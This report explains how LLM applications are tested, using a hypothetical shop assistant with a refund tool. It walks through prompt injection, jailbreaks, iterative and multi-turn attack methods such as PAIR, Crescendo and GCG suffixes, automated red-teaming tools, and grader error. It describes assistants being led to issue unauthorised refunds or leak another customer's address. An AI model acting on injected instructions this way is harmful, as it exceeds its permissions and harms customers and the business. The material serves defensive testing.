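# Testing and auditing applications built on large language models, from design to operation

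## What is being tested in an LLM application, and at which stages?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that continues whatever text it receives, one fragment (a "token") at a time. An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant, is a product that combines such a model with instructions, data sources, tools and ordinary software. Companies test these products in two main ways. In the first, their developers run automated tools that send the application stored or generated inputs and grade its responses, often at every change to the product. In the second, a dedicated security team from inside or outside the company attacks the application for a limited period, usually close to release.

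### The parts of an application

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that reads customers' emails. The assistant can search the shop's help articles, look up orders, and issue refunds of up to €100 without asking a human. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. Software places the email in a longer text that begins with the system prompt, the instructions that the shop's developers put before every email: be polite, check the order, never refund more than €100. A search component finds the help article on damaged goods and adds it to the text. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or just retrieval.

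The model, which the shop rents from a supplier over the internet, continues this text. The continuation may be a reply to the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool such as the order lookup. Ordinary code carries out the request, appends the result and sends everything back to the model, which may then request a €35 refund before drafting the answer. Engineers call an application that loops like this an agent. Permissions determine what each tool can access, such as every order in the database or only the sender's. Filters scan incoming emails and outgoing replies for content the shop wants to block, such as card numbers.

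Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, sort such parts into three layers. The outer shell holds the tools and the connections to other software, the middle layer assembles the text that goes to the model, and the core is the model itself. Behaviour gets less predictable, and testing more expensive, from the shell to the core. They also warn that many faults arise between layers. If the order lookup returns prices in cents and the labelling code marks them as euros, the model receives a price of €3,500 for a €35 kettle and declines the refund, although the lookup, the labelling code and the model might each pass a separate test.

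### How attackers get in

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many security flaws in LLM applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The model processes the system prompt, the help article and the customer's email as a single text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by getting text into the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developers'.

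The injection is direct when the attacker enters it as the application's user, and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the application reads. An assistant that answers email is a borderline case because the sender is in some sense a user, but it is simplest to count email as indirect, since the software fetches it from anyone who knows the address. A tampered help article is indirect on any definition, because the attacker need never write to the assistant. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) classes planting malicious documents in a source that the application reads as an attack on infrastructure.

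A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its makers trained or instructed it to refuse. A customer who gets abusive verse from the shop's assistant by wrapping the request in a made-up story has jailbroken it. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. The difference matters to the shop because abusive verse under its name is embarrassing, while an instruction hidden in an email can cost it money or expose another customer's address.

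Suppose such an email gets the model to request a refund for an order that the sender never placed, and the refund tool pays it. This involves two failures, which different people would repair. The model followed the wrong text, which is a model-level weakness, a flaw in how the model responds. The refund tool paid without checking that the sender owned the order, which is a system-level weakness, a flaw in how the application connects the model to data, tools, permissions and other software. The €100 limit can also fail at either level. If it is only in the system prompt, a well-crafted email may override it. If it is in the refund tool's code, it applies regardless of the model's output, but it caps only individual refunds and does not stop a thousand emails from requesting €99 each.

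Repairs to the system may work better than repairs to the model. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which intruders enter database commands into a web form. SQL injection can be fixed because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and he advises designers to limit what a fooled model can do. He passes on a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Taken strictly, this rule would forbid the shop's refund tool, because no shop lets strangers issue their own refunds. The shop has accepted a risk for convenience, and its testers have to find out how large that risk is.

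Practitioners rank both kinds of weakness high. OWASP (2026) drew on expert opinion and thousands of incidents for the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection kept first place, while excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) rose from sixth to third. Prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if practitioners overrated the danger, and incident counts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

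### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

A conventional test fixes an input and compares the output with the expected one. Developers can still test much of the assistant this way because, as Ma and colleagues point out, LLM applications still consist largely of conventional code. For example, a test can specify that the refund tool must reject €100.01. But developers can't test an apology for a cracked kettle this way, because no test can specify its exact wording.

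Testing is difficult partly because outputs vary between runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in these systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query may produce different answers that are equally acceptable. A query may also produce a bad answer only occasionally. If the assistant mishandles a certain email in 2% of runs, and the runs are independent, a developer who tries it 20 times will see no failure about two times in three (0.98 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.67). A 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once requires about 149 runs. A single passing run is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and it is more natural to express a test result as a rate over many runs.

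Correctness is also often a matter of judgement. Testers use the term "oracle" for a way of telling right outputs from wrong ones, and *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) notes that traditional testing relies on oracles that give a fixed answer. Whether a reply is helpful or suits its reader has no fixed answer, so developers use a grader, which may be a rule, a classifier or a second language model, and the grader can be wrong. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports the view that strict deterministic checks are nearly impossible for LLM-based software. That seems fair for wording but too strong for actions, since ordinary code can check whether the assistant requested a refund, for which order and for how much.

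The supplier can also update the model or withdraw a version. The same email and system prompt may then produce a different reply, even though nobody at the shop has changed the code. Ma and colleagues list the model version, the wording of the prompt and the state of the conversation among the things that outputs depend on. A test result describes one combination of model, instructions, data and tools, and it may no longer hold when any of them changes.

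### What can be tested at each stage

An application passes through six stages: design, building, pre-release, release, operation and later change. (Other divisions exist. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, count seven, from inception to retirement, with a separate stage for data.)

At the design stage there is no running application, so people test the plan. They write a threat model, which states what the shop wants to protect, from whom, and how an attacker could get in, and they check the proposed architecture against it. For example, they ask whether the part that reads strangers' emails needs to be able to issue refunds, and what the assistant must never be able to do. Majumdar and colleagues want teams to ask such questions before anyone writes code, and complain that many AI companies test only what they have already built. They argue from the history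 of security practice and do not measure the benefit of early scrutiny. Still, the refund question clearly belongs at this stage, because the answer may be to leave the refund tool out.

While building the assistant, developers can test each piece as they finish it. Conventional tests cover the refund function and the email handling. For the rest, they assemble an evaluation suite, a stored set of inputs with criteria for acceptable outputs, and run it whenever they reword the system prompt or change the search. They can also run attack software against a copy of the assistant that holds made-up orders.

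Pre-release testing covers the assembled product, from the incoming email to the refund. This is the first chance to catch faults in how the parts work together. End-stage testing, including most work by dedicated security teams, takes place at this stage.

A release gate can partly automate the decision to release a new version. This software blocks the version if, for example, more than one in a thousand test attacks obtains a refund. Testers still need to check whether the live settings match the tested ones, because a refund tool that was harmless with a test account may have much wider permissions with the real one.

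Once the assistant is in operation, the shop can examine customer emails that testers didn't anticipate. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, leaving traces of the early attempts in the logs.

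Later changes to the shop's application, such as a new help article, an added tool or a new model version, can bring back old failures. Developers therefore keep regression tests, each of which repeats the conditions of a failure they once fixed.

### Kinds of testing, and the trouble with "red teaming"

The vocabulary of testing comes from several fields, and its most popular term, red teaming, is the least settled. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to the war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) credit the US military with the term and say that red referred to the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s. These accounts are compatible if the colour came from the Prussian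 game and the US military coined the phrase. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using teams that played the attacker against classified systems.

In AI, the term "red-teaming" has spread to cover purposely provoking a model into false, hateful or otherwise unwanted output. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers did this to large language models, at an event open even to children with no programming knowledge. Gillespie and colleagues call the boundaries of AI red-teaming "fuzzy" and report that its relation to evaluation and penetration testing remains unsettled. *Organization Matters* (2025) finds the lines between red teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation increasingly blurred. Majumdar and colleagues object that the practice has become too narrow, because it looks for flaws in models and neglects the systems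 around them. Vassilev and colleagues define it as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, which would cover nearly everything a tester does. With the term so unsettled, customers so far learn little about how a chatbot was tested when a company describes it as "red-teamed".

The following distinctions are serviceable, though not every author observes them:

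- Evaluation measures how an application behaves on a stored set of inputs, many of them ordinary. For the shop it might yield the share of emails in which the assistant quoted the right returns policy.
- Automated red teaming is software that generates or replays attacks on an application and grades the responses. It yields an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful.
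- In a penetration test, security experts with the owner's permission actively look for vulnerabilities in a particular system. They might find that the order lookup opens other people's orders.
- A red-team engagement starts from an adversary with a goal, such as a fraudster who wants refunds, and leaves the route more open. The team may try to deceive the shop's staff, and the exercise also tests whether anyone notices.
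- An audit in the strict sense compares a system with stated criteria. "Security audit" has a looser use, for any bounded examination by a dedicated internal or external security team, and in that sense it includes penetration tests and red-team engagements.

The two practices that companies have to choose between, or combine, draw on these kinds of testing as follows.

| | Developers' automated testing | Security audit |
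|---|---|---|
| Who | The team that builds the application | A dedicated security team, internal or external |
| When | At each change and on a schedule, before and after release | In a bounded period, usually near release |
| What | Evaluation suites and automated red teaming, with a grader for the responses | Penetration tests and red-team engagements, led by people who choose where to look next |

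## How do the automated tools that developers run work?

Developers run two kinds of automated test on an LLM application: evaluation suites, which consist largely of ordinary inputs, and software that attacks the application. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) analyzed four attack tools and found the same design in all of them. Each tool has a collection of attackers, which supply inputs meant to provoke a bad response, and pairs every attacker with a grader, which decides whether the response was bad. The tool sends the inputs to a target, sometimes after disguising them, and compiles the graders' verdicts in a report.

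### From the target to the report

The target is whatever the tool attacks, and a connector carries messages to it and responses back. If the shop's developers connect the tool to the model they rent, they learn how that model responds to hostile text. If they connect it to a test mailbox, the same text passes through the email handling, the system prompt, the search, the filters and the tools, so the test can also reveal weaknesses in the wider system. Between these two options, Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a tool that can test a model with its protective filters as well as a bare model. Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities*, a guide from a company that makes AI testing software, has developers write the connector as a short Python function, which can call any application that Python can reach.

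In PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft, the target can be a storage account instead of a language model. PyRIT leaves a document there for the application to read later. The shop's developers could use this to plant a tampered help article in a copy of the help centre and then send a harmless email on the same subject. A tool that can only send messages would have to paste the article into the email. That would not show whether the assistant's search finds the article, or whether the model follows instructions in a help article more readily than those in a stranger's email.

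An automated testing tool attacks an application by replaying stored prompts or by having a language model write new ones. Replaying stored prompts takes few resources, but every application gets the same ones. Giskard's *How the Scan Works* points out that passing them shows only that an application withstands a known public collection, not whether it follows its own rules. A language model can write attacks on a shop's refund policy, but only if someone has described the policy to it. If the whole description is "a chatbot", the model writes generic attacks.

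Brokman and colleagues ran about 5,000 prompts against four models, and the tools that relied on stored attacks reported higher success rates. This is weak evidence that stored prompts work better, because each tool's own grader counted the successes and the targets were 2024 models tested without an application around them, so there was no shop policy to break. Suppliers can also train newer models to refuse prompts that anyone can download.

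The tool may transform a prompt before sending it to the target. PyRIT's "converters" can put a prompt in a Word document, lay it over an image or rephrase it a hundred ways, and users can apply several in sequence. Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, similarly separates a prompt's content from its delivery. According to its *Architecture*, plugins write inputs aimed at a particular weakness and strategies determine how to deliver them. This separation is useful because a filter that stops a plain request may miss the same request in another encoding. It also makes test runs large, since sending 20 requests in five forms, ten times each, takes 1,000 messages.

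The report usually gives failure rates by type of risk, along with the conversations they are based on. A reader should first check how many tests ran for each risk. Giskard gives the example of a report that shows no failures for one risk because the tool had a fixed number of tests to run and assigned none to that risk.

### How the software generates attacks

In a single-turn attack, the tool takes each prompt in a set, applies the chosen transformation, sends the result in a new conversation and grades the response. No response affects the next attempt. Some prompts end in a string of meaningless-looking characters that researchers have tuned to push a model into complying. The tuning requires access to the model's internals, and Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming* notes that most developers lack it. But *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) recounts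 that a string tuned on one model may work on others. Tools can therefore include ready-made strings.

An iterative attack learns from each response. The basic version, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is a loop between two or three models:

1. An attacker model receives a goal, such as getting the assistant to reveal another customer's order, and writes a message.
2. The tool sends the message to the target.
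3. A grader scores how close the response came to the goal.
4. If the response reached the goal, the tool records a success and stops. Otherwise the attacker model receives the response and the score, rewrites the message, and the loop returns to step 2 until the budget of attempts runs out.

A refinement called Tree of Attacks with Pruning writes several revisions at each round, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. This uses more of the allowed tries on promising attacks and makes the search less likely to get stuck on one bad idea. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by a consultant at the cybersecurity firm NVISO, cites an average of 16.2 tries to break GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A developer who sent one message per goal and saw only refusals would have been reassured too early. An iterative attack's success rate counts the goals reached within a set number of tries,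 so it means little without that number.

A multi-turn attack sends several messages in one conversation, so the target's own earlier replies become part of the text that it continues. Crescendo opens with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in steps so small that the target might not refuse any single message. Another method, GOAT, has an attacker model choose among known persuasion techniques as the conversation develops. In the version of PyRIT that Brokman and colleagues examined, the grader determined after every reply whether the attack had succeeded and whether the conversation should continue.

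Whether the shop needs multi-turn attacks depends on how its assistant handles email threads. If it treats each email separately, the developers can switch Giskard's scan to single-turn mode, which leaves out Crescendo and GOAT. If it takes earlier emails into account, they need the default mode, and their connector has to keep track of the thread because the scan sends only the newest message at each turn. Otherwise, the assistant receives the steps of an escalating attack as unrelated emails, most of them harmless.

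Some newer tools carry information from one attack to the next. Promptfoo (2025) describes an attack agent that keeps what it discovers about the target, such as a patient's identification number, and tries it later in another part of the system. Similarly, if the shop's assistant revealed an order number in one test, such an agent could use it to start a refund request in the next. A fixed list of prompts would include that sequence only if its author had thought of it.

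### String matching and model graders

The simplest graders look for particular words or patterns in the response. They cost almost nothing to run and always produce the same result for the same text, but they do badly when the meaning can't be tied to a phrase. For example, if a grader counts any response with an apology as a refusal, an assistant passes even when it apologises and then gives out an address it should have withheld.

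String matching works much better when the developers choose the string. They can add an invented customer with an invented address to the test database, and any email from the assistant to someone else that contains this address is a leak. The match would miss an address that the assistant abbreviated or translated, but false alarms seem very unlikely.

A model grader receives the response, often together with the attack and the rule in question, and returns a verdict with a reason. It can judge whether a paragraph amounts to financial advice, which has no telltale phrase to search for. One of Giskard's generators has a model write rules for each category of harm and turns each rule into an attack. A judge model then grades the response against the same rule. PyRIT offers scales and classifications as well as true-or-false scores. A scale suits iterative attacks because the attacker model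 can learn little from a series of "no" verdicts about whether its attempts are getting closer to success. Model graders sometimes pass bad responses and fail acceptable ones, and Giskard advises its users to read a failed conversation before they report a bug.

When a rule is about an action, such as a refund, ordinary code that checks the record of tool calls is a better grader than a word list or a second model, because its result doesn't depend on what the assistant wrote about the action.

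### Four tools compared

The best-known open-source tools have become more similar since Brokman and colleagues compared three of the four below in late 2024. The details here come from the makers' documentation, which reliably describes what a tool contains but doesn't show how much it finds.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares garak to nmap and Metasploit, two standard tools for testing network security. The user names a model on the command line, and by default garak runs all its probes and collects ten responses per prompt. The probes look for slurs, malicious code, leaked training data and many other general failings. Garak can also connect to an application over the web, but most of these failings are irrelevant to a shop's AI assistant whose main hazard is its refund tool.

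The *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* feature in garak is based on the observation that acceptable behaviour depends on the context in which a model is deployed. It separates the technique of an attack from the behaviour the attack is meant to produce, and records what the target does without any attack. This baseline is a sensible addition because an ordinary request might produce the same result as the attack. As of July 2026, the feature was experimental and incomplete.

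PyRIT comes from Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft's *PyRIT* now describes it as a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual testing, and a library for building new attacks. Developers configure Promptfoo with a file that names the target, its purpose, the plugins and the strategies. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* listed 157 plugins in early 2026. Version 3 of Giskard's library, a rebuild that Giskard (2026) announced in April, starts from a plain-language description of the application.

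| Tool | Intended users | Source of attacks | Grader | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's garak 0.15.0 | People who scan models from the command line | Fixed and adaptive probes | Detectors assigned to each probe | Usually a named model; an application over the web if configured |
| Microsoft's PyRIT 1.2.1 | Security professionals and machine learning engineers | Stored prompts, converters and attacker models | True-or-false, scaled, classifying or custom scorers | A model, or a whole application over the web or through a browser |
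| Promptfoo | Developers and application security teams | Plugins guided by a stated purpose, and ready-made datasets | Fixed rules and grading models | A model or an application, preferably the whole application with its tools |
| Giskard 3.0.1 | Developers who test agents in Python | Attacks that a model writes from a description, and stored collections | A judge model in the scan; also fixed rules in hand-written tests | Any application behind a Python function |

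The differences in the table may matter less than they appear to, because the tools borrow from each other. Giskard can run garak's probes against the same connected application, and Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes attacks in PyRIT inspired by garak.

The choice of tool does not determine who does the testing. Microsoft built PyRIT for specialists, but when it released the tool in 2024, it addressed machine learning engineers as well as security professionals. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team used PyRIT to move from fully manual probing to probing with automated support. An NVISO consultant, by contrast, used Promptfoo, a tool that developers can run themselves. A customer who hears that a company uses PyRIT or Promptfoo therefore learns little about whether a security specialist has ever examined the product.

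Someone still has to choose and combine the attacks these tools run, and Dheekonda and colleagues want an AI agent to do that too. Their agent takes a goal in plain language and picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 transformations. They report a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, a Meta model, with no hand-written code, and claim that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. They work for the company that makes the agent, and they tested it on a model rather than an application, so the shop can't judge from this figure how well such an agent would find a flaw in a refund tool.

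### Testing permissions and tool calls

Developers have to specify which actions an application should permit, because no attack tool can determine this on its own. For example, an assistant may send a customer the delivery address on their own order, but sending them the address on someone else's order would breach that person's privacy. In its documentation for GenAIScript, a scripting tool that can launch Promptfoo, Microsoft asks developers to state which data the application's user may not see, which actions that user can and cannot perform, and which systems the agent can reach.

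With those rules, a tool can test for access faults. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* names plugins for three classic ones. One tests for object-level faults, which at the shop would let a customer open somebody else's order. Another tests for function-level faults, which would let a customer do something reserved for staff, such as changing a price. The third tests whether the assistant respects the roles that the developers defined.

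To test the rules, the shop needs at least two invented customers with their own orders, and a connector that can write as either of them. It also needs to pass the record of tool calls to the grader, which is easy to forget. Giskard's judge model receives the description and the messages, so it has no information about the application's tools unless one of these includes it. Suppose the assistant requests a refund and then writes that it can't issue one. A judge given only the email would pass the test even though the shop lost money. If the assistant instead announced a refund it never requested, the same judge would report a loss that did not happen. Giskard lists tool-calling tests among the extra features of its paid platform.

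The NVISO consultant tried Promptfoo's access plugins on a small chatbot he had deliberately made vulnerable. It had tools for checking the weather, retrieving documents and sending email, all of which returned made-up data. Ordinary users were allowed to use only the weather tool. The chatbot relied on the model to enforce this rule, with no check in code. A short note before each message stated the user's role, and the model was supposed to refuse requests that the role didn't allow.

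At first 93.33% of the tests passed. The consultant read the conversations, found a failure that the grader had missed, and corrected the figure to 86.66%. These figures suggest that there were 15 tests and that the chatbot failed two. He then repeated the exercise with an iterative strategy, and the corrected pass rate dropped to 73.3%, or four failures. He attributes the drop to the strategy, which is plausible given how iterative attacks work. But two extra failures in 15 tests could easily be luck, and he says that another strategy will not always do better.

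His lab supports a point about design better than one about strategies. The note about roles leaves the decision to the model, as does a refund limit that is only in the system prompt. A check in the document tool's own code would apply no matter how persuasive the message was.

### Evaluation suites, regression tests and release gates

An evaluation suite works like an attack tool, except that its inputs represent ordinary use instead of attacks. Developers can write the inputs themselves, take them from past emails, or have a model draft them. Giskard's quality scan, for example, writes questions from a company's own documents and compares the application's answers with those documents. If the shop's policy allows returns for 30 days, the suite might include a customer who asks to return a toaster bought five weeks ago. A wrong answer would cost the shop money or a customer.

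OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes attack testing as a complement to ordinary evaluation, for misuse that quality tests may miss. Attack testing also needs ordinary evaluation alongside it, because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass every attack test on the refund tool. Developers who tighten the system prompt until all attacks fail need to run the ordinary tests again to measure how many honest customers, such as those with cracked kettles, the assistant now turns away.

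Both kinds of test run in the build pipeline. In continuous integration (CI), when a developer proposes a change, a server builds the changed application, runs the tests and reports the results before anyone merges the change. Giskard's *Run the Scan in CI* recommends generating attacks once, saving them in a file beside the code and replaying them for every proposed change. If each run used new attacks, developers couldn't compare the results, because a drop in the pass rate might come from harder attacks instead of a worse assistant.

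The saved file will become outdated, so developers need to generate a new one periodically, for instance when the application takes on new tasks. Giskard's *Save and Version a Scan Suite* advises giving the new file a new name and keeping the old one until both have run against the same version of the application. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, recommends keeping every test that broke the application and rerunning it after the repair, so each successful attack adds a regression test to the suite.

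The release gate is a few lines of code that check the test results against a rule. If the results break the rule, the code reports an error and the pipeline blocks the change. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives two sample rules: block on any failure, or block when fewer than 95% of tests pass. Giskard prefers blocking on any failure when the suite is small and people have already reviewed its tests. With a large generated suite, that rule would block some harmless changes because of the judge model's mistakes, so teams often set a threshold instead.

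A single threshold suits the shop poorly. With 200 tests, a 95% rule tolerates ten failures, whether they are clumsy apologies or leaked customer addresses. The shop would do better with two gates. One would block on any forbidden action that code can verify, and the other would apply a threshold to wording, where the judge model's mistakes affect the count.

Developers also have to decide what triggers the tests. Promptfoo's sample workflow runs them when the prompt files change. The shop would have to add triggers for changes to its tools' code and its search settings. An update by the model's supplier would still not trigger any tests, so the shop also needs scheduled runs.

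### From a description to a blocked change

The shop's developers begin by writing in the description that the assistant answers customers' emails, may look up the sender's own orders, may refund up to €100, and must not reveal anything about other customers. As they write this, they notice that the system prompt doesn't specify whether the €100 limit applies to each refund, each order or each customer. They decide to apply it to each order.

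They then choose which risks to prioritize. The top risks are disclosure of another customer's order, refunds above the limit, refunds to people who never placed the order, and hidden instructions in emails and help articles. Malicious code and leaked training data go to the bottom of the list.

The tool uses the description and these risks to generate 40 tests around two invented customers, Anna and Ben. In one, Anna says she is collecting a parcel for Ben and asks where it will arrive. In another, she asks for a refund on a €140 coffee machine. In a third, she asks for a €90 refund on an order and, later in the thread, for another €90 on the same order. The developers read the tests, discard a few that make no sense for a shop and write replacements.

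The developers run each test ten times, for a total of 400 runs. Code checks the record of tool calls for lookups of Ben's orders on Anna's behalf and adds up the refunds for each order. A string search checks the replies for Ben's invented address, and a judge model assesses whether the assistant explained its decisions properly. The current version of the assistant passes the checks on actions in all 400 runs, and the developers save the tests as their baseline.

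A month later, a developer who wants complaints settled faster rewrites the system prompt so that the assistant finds the order and resolves the problem without asking further questions. The pipeline replays the saved tests. In six of the ten coffee machine runs, the model now requests a €140 refund, but the refund tool's code rejects every request, so no money leaves the shop. In three of the ten parcel runs, the assistant looks up Ben's order and sends his address to Anna. The gate for forbidden actions blocks the change.

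The order lookup returns any order to anyone who gets the model to request it, a system-level weakness that the old wording had only hidden. Restoring that wording would probably make the test pass again, but the weakness would remain, so the developer changes the lookup to return only orders placed from the sender's email address. When the pipeline runs again, the parcel test passes and stays in the suite as a regression test.

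This time the ordinary evaluation suite blocks the change, because the assistant can no longer find the orders of several test customers who ordered from one email address and wrote from another. The shop now has to decide how such customers should prove who they are.

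## How far can an automated pass or fail be trusted?

The shop's developers ran 40 saved tests ten times each, and the assistant passed the checks on actions in all 400 runs. This result can still mislead them if the assistant has a fault that happened not to show in those runs (sampling error) or if the grader misjudged some responses (grading error). Running more tests reduces sampling error but not grading error.

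### How many runs does a pass need?

Suppose the assistant mishandles a certain kind of email with probability p, independently each time. A single run passes with probability 1 − p, so n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, 60 runs reveal a failure only 45% of the time, and it takes 300 runs to reach 95%.

Usually developers have seen no failures and want to know how high the failure rate, p, could still be. The conventional 95% upper bound is the largest p at which n runs would all pass 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1%. After ten clean runs of a single test, it is 26% (the approximation, which is rough for small n, gives 30%), so ten passes are weak evidence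 even about that one test case.

A test suite can easily miss a fault that occurs many times a day in a busy application. If an assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations, 500 tests have about a 61% chance of missing the fault, and developers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 50,000 conversations a day, the same fault produces about 50 failures a day. That may be tolerable if each failure is a clumsy apology, but not if it leaks someone's address.

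The bound also holds only for the kinds of input that the developers tested. Repeating one email ten times shows how much the assistant's response to that email varies, but adds no new attacks. If the shop's 40 tests were a random draw from everything its tool could generate, the right bound on the share of such attacks that succeed within ten tries would be about 3/40, or 7.5%, rather than 3/400. Even that is generous, because the developers rewrote some of the tests by hand, so the tests are not a random draw. No bound of this kind covers attacks that the tool would never generate, or a person who changes tactics after each refusal.

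The n in these formulas should count only attacks that reached the target. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. If a tool planned 500 attacks and sent only 75, a clean result would support a bound of 4% instead of 0.6%. Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacker model to avoid these refusals, but in conversations of more than about 15 turns it stopped attacking and began thanking the target for its insights. A tool that records such a conversation as a pass makes the application look safer than it is.

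His main experiment also shows how little one can conclude from a small sample. The attacker pursued five goals against each of three leading models from early 2026, with one conversation per combination. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a successful attack, a rate of 26.7%. If the conversations are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 8% to 55%. One model failed in two of its five conversations and the other two models failed in one each, so the difference between a 40% failure rate and a 20% one is a single conversation. Owiredu-Ashley warns readers not to treat any of these figures as a stable property of a model.

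### How often are graders wrong?

In their 2024 comparison of attack tools, Brokman and colleagues also measured how often the graders were wrong. They hand-labelled more than 1,000 responses to attacks from garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval, a Meta tool that mainly tests code-writing models. The graders in all four tools made notable errors. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, in garak. Model graders were more reliable overall than word lists.

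One grading rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a response in which the model agreed to produce unethical content. Another rule missed a successful attack because the response lacked a colon. A model grader identified the harmful help in a reply but passed it anyway because the reply also contained a refusal. In another test, a model writing the rules invented a requirement that the target should include a reporting mechanism for its users, and the grader then failed a good refusal for lacking one.

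The 37% figure is out of date because the makers have replaced the versions that Brokman and colleagues tested. Their proposed remedy is still sensible: a tool should not count as able to test for a type of attack if its grader falls below a set accuracy for that type, however many attacks the tool contains.

More recent evidence is less reassuring than one might hope. Makers of graders usually validate them against human labels on a fixed set of responses, and often report high agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether graders do as well on the responses that attacks produce, which may be garbled or unlike anything in the validation set. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and sent them to four models that anyone can download. They used five methods:

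- plain requests, repeated
- GCG, which adds a tuned string of characters to the request
- a version of GCG that also uses a grader's verdicts to tune the string
- Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, in which an attacker model rewrites the request after each response
- best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts with randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a grader rates most harmful

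People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or above as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people who had passed a short quiz to label the rest. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

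Only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful according to the human labels. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts give 22%.) The researchers then drew a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested four other graders on it, all published tools for judging harmful content. Their average accuracy was barely better than guessing, at 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another.

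Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and target. On plain requests, the HarmBench grader was right about 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's. Making a grader stricter or more lenient did not help much. For one grader and one target, a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Chance would be 50%.

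These errors can change which attack looks most effective. The researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N dropped from first place to last. This can happen because the chance of a false success grows with the number of responses sampled. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 300 harmless responses have a 95% chance of producing at least one false success, and 10,000 are almost certain to. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of declaring success at the first.

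The coin flip in the title describes accuracy on hard cases. StrongREJECT had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so accuracy over a complete test run would be higher. The graders were specialised classifiers, and the strongest current models might do better. The labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model was willing to help, even when its instructions would not work, so some disagreements could reflect a grader's stricter definition of harm rather than a mistake. But these caveats do little to make a reported attack success rate more reliable, because that rate counts flagged responses, and nearly four in five of those here were harmless.

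The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests that graders judge more consistently, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This smaller set suits academic comparisons of attacks, but a shop still has to test for leaked addresses even if leaks are hard to grade. It can design the test so that a leak is easy to recognize, as its developers did by giving Ben an invented address.

### Do several graders do better than one?

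If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But graders tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four graders were nearly unanimous on several requests and still disagreed with the human labels. On responses that the other three had all misjudged, one grader was right only 17% of the time, although independent mistakes would have left it right about half the time.

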